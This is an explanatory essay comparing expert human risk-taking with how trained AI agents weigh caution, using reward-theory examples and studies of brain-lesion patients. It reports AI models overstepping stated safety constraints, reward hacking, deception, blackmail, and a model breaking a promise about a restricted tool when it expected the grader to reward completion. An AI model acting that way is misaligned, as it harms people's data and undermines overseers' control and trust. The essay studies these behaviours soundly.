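# Human Expert Risk-Taking and Trained AI Agents: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

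## What the comparison with human experts claims

People who forecast how AI agents will behave often compare them to mountain guides, pilots, surgeons and other skilled people in dangerous jobs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools or controls to complete a task, such as editing files on a server, sending emails or steering a drone. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a vast body of writing. Developers are giving agents longer jobs with less supervision, so it matters how cautious the agents will be. Caution here means giving up speed or success to lower the chance or size of harm. Guides and pilots have a much longer track record than AI agents, and researchers have theories about why skilled people take the risks they take. It is doubtful how much of this applies to agents, since a language model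 cannot die on a mountain as a guide can.

### The seasoned guide

A prominent version of the comparison appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company released to a limited set of partners in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic says in it that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that the model's behaviour came closest to what its developers wanted. Anthropic also says, in apparent contradiction, that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

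Anthropic reconciles the two with a mountaineering analogy. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice does, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous parts of those climbs. The gain in scope and capability can outweigh the gain in caution. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news report on the release, paraphrased the metaphor as caution and capability tending to cancel each other out. Anthropic goes further, claiming that the danger may grow, but presents this only as a possibility.

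The company gives three reasons why greater capability makes a model riskier. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention, whether that intention comes from a flaw in its own drives or from a dangerous misreading of the user's request, and Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computer systems makes this worse. It often solves problems in ways an average user would not think of, so a casual observer has more trouble noticing when it goes wrong. Because it usually works, people give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and watch it less. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, made much the same argument without the mountain analogy.

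Anthropic describes what went wrong in a few dozen significant incidents with earlier versions of the model as mostly "reckless" behaviour. A footnote defines this as shorthand for cases where the model appears to ignore common-sense or stated safety constraints. The company adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning or its assessment of the risk. In everyday use, a reckless driver knows the danger and carries on, but a model that is reckless in Anthropic's sense may have misjudged the danger or never considered it.

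By September 2026, in an account of later cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic was describing recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This is closer to a claim about disposition than the footnote's version is. The footnote's version works better for comparing people and machines because an observer can apply it to either from a record of what happened.

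### Skill, caution and exposure

The guide analogy bundles together things that can move separately. Skill is what the guide is able to do, and caution is what the guide gives up for safety. Exposure is how many dangerous situations the guide enters and how much harm is possible in each. A simple formula keeps them apart:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of failure per task × harm per failure

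"Expected" means the average over many repetitions. Exposure determines the number of tasks and the harm per failure. Skill, caution and task difficulty all affect the chance of failure. Skill also has an indirect effect, because it determines which tasks the guide gets. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the multiplication.

| Invented case | Climbs per season | Chance of accident per climb | People hurt per accident | Expected people hurt per season |
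|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice on easy routes | 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Seasoned guide on the same easy routes | 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Seasoned guide on the routes clients want | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.4 |

On identical routes the seasoned guide is five times safer than the novice. On the routes that clients pay for, the guide's chance of an accident per climb is half the novice's. But the guide makes twice as many climbs, and each accident hurts four people instead of one, so the expected number of people hurt is four times the novice's. In general, expected harm rises whenever the number of tasks multiplied by the harm per failure grows by a larger factor than the chance of failure falls. Here the chance of failure fell by a factor of 2 and that product grew by a factor of 8.

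The seasoned guide could get back to the novice's 0.1 by becoming four times safer on the hard routes, or by leading 25 climbs instead of 100. Anthropic tried measures of both kinds with Mythos Preview. It adjusted the model's training with the reckless behaviour in mind, and it urged outside users not to deploy the model where such actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. One of the main claims in the safety case Anthropic has since made, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), is that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

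The fit between guide and model is loose in one respect that matters a good deal. More skill lowers a guide's chance of an accident on any given climb. For an agent that oversteps a limit, more skill can do the opposite. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the April card, the company reasons that a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. The chance of failure then splits in two:

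chance of failure = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Better training may make an agent less likely to attempt something, but an agent that is better at working around restrictions is more likely to succeed if it tries. Anthropic also leaves "honest mistakes" out of that assessment, but when a careful guide has an accident, most people picture an honest mistake, such as misjudging the snow or placing an anchor badly.

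The average also doesn't show how much harm can happen at once. Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so a thousand of them may all misjudge the same situation in the same way, while a thousand guides would each make a separate judgement. Even if expected harm is equal in the two cases, the worst day will be far worse with the copies.

Anthropic's comparison assumes that the seasoned guide is more careful than the novice. The evidence that a more capable model is also more careful is mixed. All the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked safer than their predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated the model's propensities and decisions. But the company concedes that its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the reckless behaviour occurred, so the claim of greater care rests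 partly on tests that did not reproduce those conditions well. In June 2026 Anthropic placed the newer and more capable Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour.

The company's overall risk ratings have risen too. In April it put the risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low. Anthropic attributed the September change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That seems to be a doubt about the chance of failure more than a finding about exposure, so the change doesn't clearly support the guide's arithmetic.

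### The guide and the engine

Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, call Anthropic's analogy "faulty" in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They argue that it presents the risk from AI as a matter of trust negotiated between an expert and a client, when people actually have an operational dependency on a machine. Casting the software as a seasoned guide makes it look like a person, and makes the risk look like something that adventurers chose. They propose an aircraft analogy instead, in which the public are passengers and AI is the engine and to some extent the plane itself.

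The same multiplication applies to engines. An engine that fails half as often per hour as another can still cause more deaths in total if airlines fit it to larger aircraft and fly them on longer routes. Verma and Tkeshelashvili appear to accept this, since their own short answer to Anthropic's puzzle is that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. Their objection refutes all or part of the picture but does not affect the arithmetic.

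The picture still matters because people base forecasts on it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili rightly point out that a guide's client agrees to the risk of a climb, while the people who depend on a company's servers usually have no say in how far the company trusts its agents. Their aircraft comparison is also more realistic about who controls exposure to risk. A guide can refuse to go in bad weather. An AI agent can refuse a request, but its developer and users mostly decide how large its job is and which tools it has. This fits Verma and Tkeshelashvili's advice to rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated re-authorisation.

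The comparison with an engine is poor in other respects. Engines do not choose between routes to a goal, search for ways around obstacles or conceal what they have done. The warning signs that Verma and Tkeshelashvili themselves draw from Anthropic's card include deception and acquiring unauthorised resources, and engines do not fail in these ways. An agent selects among actions, so it makes sense to ask how it ranks a risky action against a safe one. It is still an open question whether it has any of a guide's reasons for preferring the safe one.

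A guide has at least one very strong reason to be careful that neither Anthropic's passage nor the reply mentions, which is that the guide is on the same rope as the client. The guide could be hurt or killed, and so has a personal stake, meaning something that the decision-maker itself loses when an action goes wrong. But fatigue impairs judgement late in a long day, and some people seek out danger because they enjoy it. A client's death damages a guide's reputation, though concern for reputation may also push the guide towards a summit that the client has paid for. Guides can also pick up sloppy habits from colleagues as easily as good ones. Because some of these human features encourage care and others undermine it, we can't tell from their absence alone whether a decision-maker without them would be more or less careful.

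### How a language-model agent comes about

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives passages of text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. Anthropic lists the material for its September 2026 models as public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. A network that predicts such material well has learned much of what people have written about avalanches, near misses and regret, but it has had none of the experiences they describe.

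Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on examples of the behaviour they want and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result and strengthens whatever led to a high score, including shortcuts the grader missed, a problem called reward hacking. Anthropic's stated aim for post-training is an assistant that behaves according to the company's "constitution", a published description of the values and conduct it wants from Claude.

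Engineers make an agent by connecting the trained model to tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. During training, an accident counts against an action only if the grader lowers the score for it. In everyday use there is usually no score, and the agent acts on whatever tendencies it acquired in the two stages of training.

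### Four expectations about caution

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how careful the resulting agent will be. Suppose a permission check blocks the last step of an agent's long job, and the agent could use a workaround that might damage someone else's data.

One might expect the agent to be less careful than a human expert, and to put finishing the job first, because nothing happens to it if the data are lost. This argument's weak point is its assumption that only a personal loss can make a decision-maker careful. A training score that heavily penalises harm to others might have the same effect as a human expert's fear of falling.

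Training may give an AI agent a motive for recklessness even though it lacks the fatigue, professional pride and taste for danger that can make human experts reckless. The absence of these weaknesses is a reason to expect the agent to stop and ask instead, but it doesn't give the agent a motive for care. Anthropic found that the reckless incidents generally happened while the model was trying to complete a difficult task that a user had set. That behavior resembles a climber's fixation on the summit, though it doesn't require an ego.

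A third view is that both arguments focus on the wrong factors, and that agents are about as careful as their training makes them. The history of Mythos Preview gives this some support. After Anthropic changed the training, it saw no more of the severe incidents, although the final model still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings. The *Alignment Risk Update* gives an example of how a habit carries over, in which a model learns in training to pass software tests by writing in the expected answers and then does the same in real work. But one can credit any behaviour to training after the fact, so this view is informative only when someone predicts the behaviour from the training beforehand, which is hard. Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking while Mythos Preview was in training but could not tell how it would generalise to real use.

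The remaining expectation is that agents will be roughly human-like, because they learned from human text. An agent could act as frightened or overconfident people do without feeling fear. There is some evidence that pretraining leaves such patterns. Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models acting as agents stems from a pattern learned in pretraining that post-training did not sufficiently suppress. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave six models and 100 people the same three decision tasks, including steering a drone through uncertain wind, and found that some of the models have a stable risk attitude, meaning a consistent way of ranking a gamble against a sure outcome of equal average value. A stable attitude may not be human-like, though, and it could come from pretraining or post-training. It is also unclear which humans an agent would resemble,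 because the training text includes careful guides, careless ones and a lot of fiction.

These expectations overlap, and the view that training decides can include parts of the others. All of them concern the chance of failure per task and don't account for the number of tasks. If an agent does ten thousand jobs in the time a guide leads a hundred climbs, and each failure does equal harm, the agent's failure rate per job must be a hundredth of the guide's rate per climb for the total expected harm to be the same.

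## What reward theory predicts for an agent with no personal stake

Whether an agent will risk someone else's data to finish a job depends partly on what its training rewarded. In standard reinforcement learning theory, an agent maximises expected return, the probability-weighted average of the total reward from a way of acting.

An agent that has no personal stake and maximises average reward is risk-neutral in reward. It is indifferent between a sure 50 points and a coin toss for 0 or 100, since both average 50, and it takes the toss if the prize rises to 101. Most people would want much more than one extra point before giving up the sure 50. Any caution in the agent therefore has to come from how the task or objective is set up. Designers can take points off for harm. An accident can end the run, so that the agent loses the reward it would have collected later. Designers can also replace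 the plain average with an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

An agent that is risk-neutral about points is not necessarily risk-neutral about what the points measure. Suppose a designer awards 10 points for rescuing one file and only 15 for rescuing two. An agent that maximises average points will then prefer rescuing one file for certain (10 points) to a coin toss between rescuing two and rescuing none (7.5 points on average), so it is risk-averse about files.

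Who suffers a loss also makes no difference to the mathematics. A penalty for wiping a stranger's database counts as much as an equal penalty for wrecking the agent's own hardware.

### When a shortcut pays

In a hypothetical example, a grader gives an agent 1 point for completing a task and nothing for failing. If the agent works carefully, it succeeds with probability 0.70. A shortcut raises this to 0.80 but causes some harm with probability p, for which the grader deducts C points.

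expected return from careful work = 0.70

expected return from the shortcut = 0.80 − p × C

An agent gains by taking a shortcut when the added reward exceeds p × C, where p is the chance that the shortcut causes an accident and C is the penalty for that accident. Suppose a success earns 1, the shortcut adds 0.10, and p is 0.001. The penalty must then exceed 100 to deter the agent, which is more than the reward for a hundred successes.

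The necessary penalty grows quickly as harms get rarer or harder to detect. If the chance of harm is one in a million, C must exceed 100,000. If the chance is still 0.001 but the grader detects only one accident in ten, C must exceed 1,000. If the grader never detects the harm, C is effectively zero, and the shortcut raises expected reward however likely or severe the harm is.

Some scoring schemes cannot impose a penalty of this size because the score never goes below zero. Suppose a grader cancels the point for success whenever it detects harm. If harm is equally likely in successful and failed attempts, the shortcut's expected score is 0.80 × (1 − p), which is higher than 0.70 for any p below 0.125. An agent maximising that score would accept a 12% chance of harm to raise its success rate by 10 percentage points.

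Training may also fail to discourage a shortcut that rarely causes harm, because the training software has no access to p and works only from the model's attempts. When p is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand attempts at the shortcut include no accident. In that case C is never deducted, however large it is, and training strengthens the shortcut.

A guide considering an unsafe route faces the same calculation, but the guide's penalty, C, includes the loss of their own life. The practical advantage of a personal stake is that the penalty is large and applies without anyone having to detect the fall or decide how much to deduct.

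### Capped losses and the wish to keep playing

An agent may have something like a stake if an accident stops it from collecting further reward. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using an agent with a budget, which could be money, energy or a user's patience. Each reward adds to the budget or subtracts from it, and the agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero.

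The agent cannot lose more than it has. If its budget is b and an outcome is worth R, the reward that it actually experiences is the larger of R and −b. With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 feels to the agent like a loss of 10, and the other 90 falls on somebody else. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, meaning a cap on the decision-maker's own losses, so that harm beyond the cap does not affect its choice. The value of the agent's position then has two parts:

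value at budget b = average capped reward from this action + average value of the position that follows

The first part favours gambling, because the cap limits losses but not gains. The second part favours safety, because an agent that runs out of budget can't earn any more reward.

Their main example is an AI assistant that must choose how to answer an impatient user. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme (very detailed) one.

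| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Average when losses stop at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.90, −20 with probability 0.10 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 with probability 0.95, −100 with probability 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

Without a cap on losses, the moderate answer has the higher expected reward, 7 against 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the cap reduces the possible loss from 20 to 10 for the moderate answer and from 100 to 10 for the extreme one. The extreme answer then has the higher expected reward, 9 against 8. The cap causes this switch without anyone having given the assistant a preference for risk. With the same numbers, the extreme answer has the higher expected reward in the last round whenever the budget is below 50.

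The same objective can lead an agent to avoid risk, ignore it or seek it, depending on the agent's budget and how long it expects to continue. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget and a long future may give up reward now to survive, and that as the future gets longer it will do so for smaller and smaller improvements in its chance of survival. With a large enough budget, it ignores survival and takes the action with the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget and little time left gambles.

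They also tried a version of the problem on language models available in early 2025. The player starts with $1, is out of the game if the money runs out, and each round chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an average final sum of about $6.88 and starting with silver gives $6.50, because a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. With ten rounds, silver is the better start. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both, and the reasoning models also switched to silver in the short game when told to answer without thinking.

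Strikingly, more thought led to more risk here, but this was an informal trial rather than a statistical study. The prompt also described the model as a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns, so the trial tested whether models could find the best gamble under instructions, not whether they are inclined to gamble.

In this model, a bigger penalty for the very bad outcome does not make the assistant less reckless. If the budget is 10, changing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 makes no difference, because the agent receives −10 either way. The designer has to reward something safe instead. In the example, asking for more detail is the only action that leaves the user neutral, so raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9 would make the assistant ask. If every available action carried some chance of the very bad outcome, no adjustment of the rewards could rule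 it out.

The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, none of which holds for a language model editing files. It still seems useful for spotting dangerous moments, such as when an agent is near the end of a failing job and its score can't drop below zero. The agent then has almost nothing to lose by trying something drastic. Human experts' losses are also capped, even where legal liability deters them. A purely selfish guide who would die in a fall loses no more if the fall also kills four clients than if it kills one.

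### Walking along the cliff

A standard textbook example shows how caution can arise from an agent's own mistakes. The agent moves around a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs right beside the cliff, and a longer one goes through the upper part of the grid. While learning, the agent makes one move in ten at random to discover new routes.

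Two learning methods, called Q-learning and SARSA, settle on different routes. Both keep an estimate of how good each move is from each square, and after every move they shift that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + value of the best next move

SARSA target = reward + value of the next move the agent actually makes

Q-learning rates a square on the cliff's edge as if the agent will always move perfectly from there, so it learns the route along the edge. But during training one move in ten is random, and about a quarter of random moves along the edge go over the cliff, so each step there has a 1 in 40 chance of a fall. At 100 points per fall, this adds an average of 2.5 points to the usual penalty of 1 point per step. SARSA's estimates include these falls, so it learns the longer, safer route. The Q-learning agent keeps falling off during training and scores worse overall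 than the SARSA agent.

Fear of falling plays no part in either SARSA or Q-learning. SARSA stays farther from the cliff edge only because it accounts for the agent's own random moves, and if those are gradually phased out, both methods end up on the edge. SARSA is like a guide who plans a route for the party's likely stumbles, and Q-learning is like one who plans for perfect footwork. In both cases it makes sense to go nearer the edge as footing improves, which is a reason to doubt that a more skilled agent will keep a wider margin.

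Reinforcement learning for language models is closer to SARSA in this respect, because the grader scores what the model did, including its mistakes. A model trained this way should leave a margin for the mistakes it made in training. If it makes different mistakes in deployment, or if the same mistakes do more damage there, the margin may be much too small.

### Death as a score of zero

In the cliff example, an agent that falls simply starts again. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine what real death would mean for a reward maximiser. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate but that no one could build, and a variant that already knows its environment. They define death as the agent receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and prove that for such an agent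 this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

If death counts as zero reward, how bad it is for the agent depends on the other rewards. If they run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If they run from −1 to 0, death is the best available outcome, and the agent seeks it. Subtracting 1 from every reward usually leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it makes the agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

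The same problem arises in the cliff example, where the agent loses a point with every move. If a fall ended the run with no further penalty, the best policy would be to walk off the cliff at once. So we can't assume that a reward-trained agent will act to prolong its run, or that it won't. A human guide's wish to live doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

Martin and colleagues also show that surviving misleads AIXI about how dangerous its world is. AIXI weighs two hypotheses that differ only in whether the world is dangerous or safe. Each time it takes a risk and survives, it assigns more probability to the safe one. Only its own death could be evidence for the dangerous one, and it cannot learn from that. In the long run it becomes certain that it will survive the actions it is taking, however dangerous they are, though it may still believe that some action it has never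 tried would kill it.

Human experts are in the same position with respect to their own fatal errors. Suppose a climber thinks it equally likely that a slope is safe or that it kills one visitor in ten. After twenty uneventful visits, the climber should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 11%. The inference is sound, but every climber who survives to make it becomes more confident that the slope is safe, including those whose slope does kill one visitor in ten. People can correct for this by learning from near misses and from what happened to others.

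An agent trained in simulation can learn from fatal errors, because a simulated death is one more attempt with a bad score, and the software that updates the weights carries on afterwards. If a manoeuvre destroys a drone once in a thousand flights, then 100,000 simulated flights will include about a hundred crashes, and the learner can estimate the danger from direct experience, which no pilot can do. This is a reason to think that a trained agent's caution could match the danger better than an expert's does, and it matters when researchers compare mice with learning agents in the same task.

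But the advantage depends on the simulator including the hazard at roughly its true frequency and the grader lowering the score when it occurs. Both are easier to arrange for a drone crash than for an office agent deleting a file that a colleague will need next month. Training simulations are likely to have trouble with long office jobs, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview did with long sessions.

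### Scoring that rewards a guess

An agent that doesn't know whether an action is safe can often stop and ask, but many scoring schemes give it no reason to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) analyses the simplest case, in which a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so a model that maximises its expected score should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

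They propose to reverse this with a stated confidence threshold t. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a mistake now loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score of an answer becomes:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9.

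Few influential benchmarks work this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks a model to repair real software and scores it on whether the repair passes a set of tests. They also point out that such scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification. An agent that stops at a permission check to ask its user gets the same zero as one that tried and failed, which is the shortcut rule with C set to zero.

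Human exams mostly reward bluffing too, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. But exams are a small part of how people learn, and someone who invents facts elsewhere is soon embarrassed. A model trained largely through exams doesn't get that correction.

The penalty works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate, as it often is in pretrained models. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. Models may lose some of this accuracy afterwards. An overconfident agent would pass the threshold and act too often, even under a well-chosen penalty.

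Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They settle for stating thresholds openly in the instructions, even if the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. This is a reasonable compromise for questions of fact, but for an agent with access to a company's servers, the penalty should mainly reflect the size of the harm.

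### Training on the worst cases

So far the agent has maximised an average, but developers can change the objective so that bad outcomes count for more. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The cutoff for that fraction is the value at risk, the lowest score that at least a fraction α of outcomes fall at or below. At α = 1, conditional value at risk is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst outcome.

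When the measure is applied to the assistant with no cap on its losses, the assistant's choice depends on α. At α = 0.05, the worst twentieth of moderate answers all score −20 and the worst twentieth of extreme answers all score −100, while asking for more detail scores 1, so the assistant asks. It keeps asking until α reaches one third, where the moderate answer also scores 1. Above one third it gives the moderate answer, and it doesn't give the extreme answer at any α.

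The effect on the shortcut is larger. With p at 0.001, an agent that maximised its average score needed a penalty of over 100 points to avoid the shortcut. An agent that maximises the average of its worst 1% of attempts needs a penalty of only a little over 1 point. With careful work, those attempts are all plain failures and score 0. With the shortcut, they include the harmful attempts, so any penalty that pushes the harmful attempts below zero is enough. But this agent also ignores the 10-percentage-point gain in its success rate, and would turn down many shortcuts that a sensible person would take.

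*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model to maximise the average score of the worst α-fraction of its responses to each prompt, instead of the average over all of them. *RiskPO* (2025) uses a risk-averse objective to train reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and reports that this keeps the model from becoming overconfident too early and lets it solve more problems. This suggests that risk-averse training need not reduce capability. But the risk in that work is a low score on a reasoning problem, and it is unclear whether a model trained to avoid low scores would also take care to avoid damage.

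No objective of this kind helps with harm that the grader misses. If an attempt succeeds but also causes a disaster the grader doesn't detect, it scores 1 point and counts among the best outcomes, so a measure of the worst outcomes excludes it. Learning about the worst 1% also takes many attempts, since most fall outside it.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

The analysis above assumes that the agent maximises reward, but some researchers think this misdescribes what training produces. They see reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to want rubbish in bins, or may just acquire a habit of grabbing things that look like rubbish, without representing the reward. After training, there is usually no reward to pursue. If this is right, a calculation using p and C describes the pressure on an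 agent during training, but we may learn little from it about how the finished agent chooses.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a partial answer in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Training selects behaviour that scores well, whatever produces it. An agent that wants reward, an agent that complies to gain influence later, and an agent with a collection of narrow habits can all score equally well, so training on the score alone does not favour one over another. If an unpunished shortcut raises the score, training pushes all three towards taking it. They may behave quite differently from one another in situations unlike those in training.

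Selection is also incomplete. Mallen and Shlegeris note that pretraining still substantially influences current models, and that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain kinds of cheating because they never happened to try them. Such a model can be more careful than its reward function would justify. Developers also test models before release and change the training of those that misbehave, which selects for looking careful in tests.

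In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on how far actual models pursue reward. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. If a model's behavior doesn't depend on what the grader rewards, the two copies should not side with the grader more than with the leadership.

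In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish the job. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so whether it kept its promise depended much less on what it thought would score well.

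The rise was uneven across tests, and the documents may have drawn attention to promises, since both sets reduced the early version's rate of broken promises to well below its starting level. The o3 that OpenAI released also went through safety training, which these versions did not. Still, the result is hard to explain if reinforcement learning leaves models with only habits. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

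For a model like this, C in the shortcut rule is the penalty the model believes applies, which may be higher or lower than the true penalty. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may stop behaving well when it expects no grading. An agent could expect no grading for much of its ordinary work.

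## How fear, pain, fatigue and thrill change human risk-taking

An agent trained on reward can in theory be careful without fear. Neurologists can study whether the same is true of people, because some brain injuries dull a person's emotions but leave intelligence intact. These patients, along with people born unable to feel pain, provide the nearest human test of whether a lack of fear or pain makes AI agents reckless.

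### Patients who kept investing

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave 41 people $20 each and 20 chances to invest $1. Fifteen had long-standing damage to brain regions that process emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eye sockets; four to areas that register the state of the body; and three to the amygdala, which lies deep in the brain and is important for fear. Seven others had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 19 had no brain damage.

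In each round, a player could keep the dollar or invest it in a coin toss that returned either $2.50 or nothing. Investing returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time had only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20. Players used play money but expected a gift certificate for whatever they had left.

| Group | People | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum |
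|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related regions | 15 | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Damage elsewhere | 7 | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |
| No damage | 19 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |

All three groups began by investing in most rounds. The players with intact emotions then became more reluctant to invest, especially after a loss, while the patients with emotional damage kept investing. Each coin toss was independent of the one before it, so a loss was no reason to stop.

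The investment rates are better evidence than the final sums, which depended heavily on luck. At the rates they invested, the patients with emotion-related brain damage should have finished with about $24.20 on average, and the patients with brain damage elsewhere with about $23.

Shiv and colleagues had expected something like this because of loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Most people refuse a 50–50 chance to win $200 or lose $150, although it is worth $25 on average. If someone counts losses λ times as heavily as gains, the gamble is worth this much to them:

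value of a 50–50 gamble = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

This gamble has a negative value whenever λ is above 1.33. In the investment game, investing the dollar leaves a player either $1.50 better off or $1 worse off than keeping it, so a player with λ above 1.5 should refuse. But if λ were fixed, that player would refuse from the first round. The healthy players invested less often as the game went on, which looks more like a reaction to the losses themselves.

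Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs tested loss aversion more directly in 2010, with two patients who had damage to the amygdala. One gamble offered a 50–50 chance of winning $20 or losing $15. According to Caltech, both patients took risky gambles much more often than people of the same age and education without the damage, and they showed no aversion to losing money. Their λ in the formula was no higher than about 1. Camerer interpreted this to mean that the amygdala is critical for triggering caution about gambles that might lose.

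Other studies agree that such patients gamble more but cast some doubt on that explanation. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients with a rare disease in which the amygdala degenerates from birth. Both gambled more than controls, but they still chose differently when the same options were described as losses instead of gains, a bias that many researchers had attributed to the amygdala. *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses* reports that amygdala damage impaired choices about potential gains but not choices about potential losses, which fits poorly with the idea that the amygdala's main job here is to make people wary of losing.

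Some independent evidence also supports the claim that damage to emotional processing can improve betting. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* describes a patient, MJ, with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. MJ's bets followed the expected chance of winning more closely than healthy people's did, and depended less on the size of the previous bet.

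### Patients who stayed with the losing decks

All fifteen patients who did well in the investment game had done badly on an older test, the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced in 1994. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviews the task critically and in detail.

A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know how large the penalties are or how often they come. Ten cards from deck B pay $1,000 but include one $1,250 penalty, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck D pay $500 and include one $250 penalty, for a net gain of $250. Deck A has the same total payout and penalty as B, and C has the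 same as D, but A and C split the penalty into five smaller ones.

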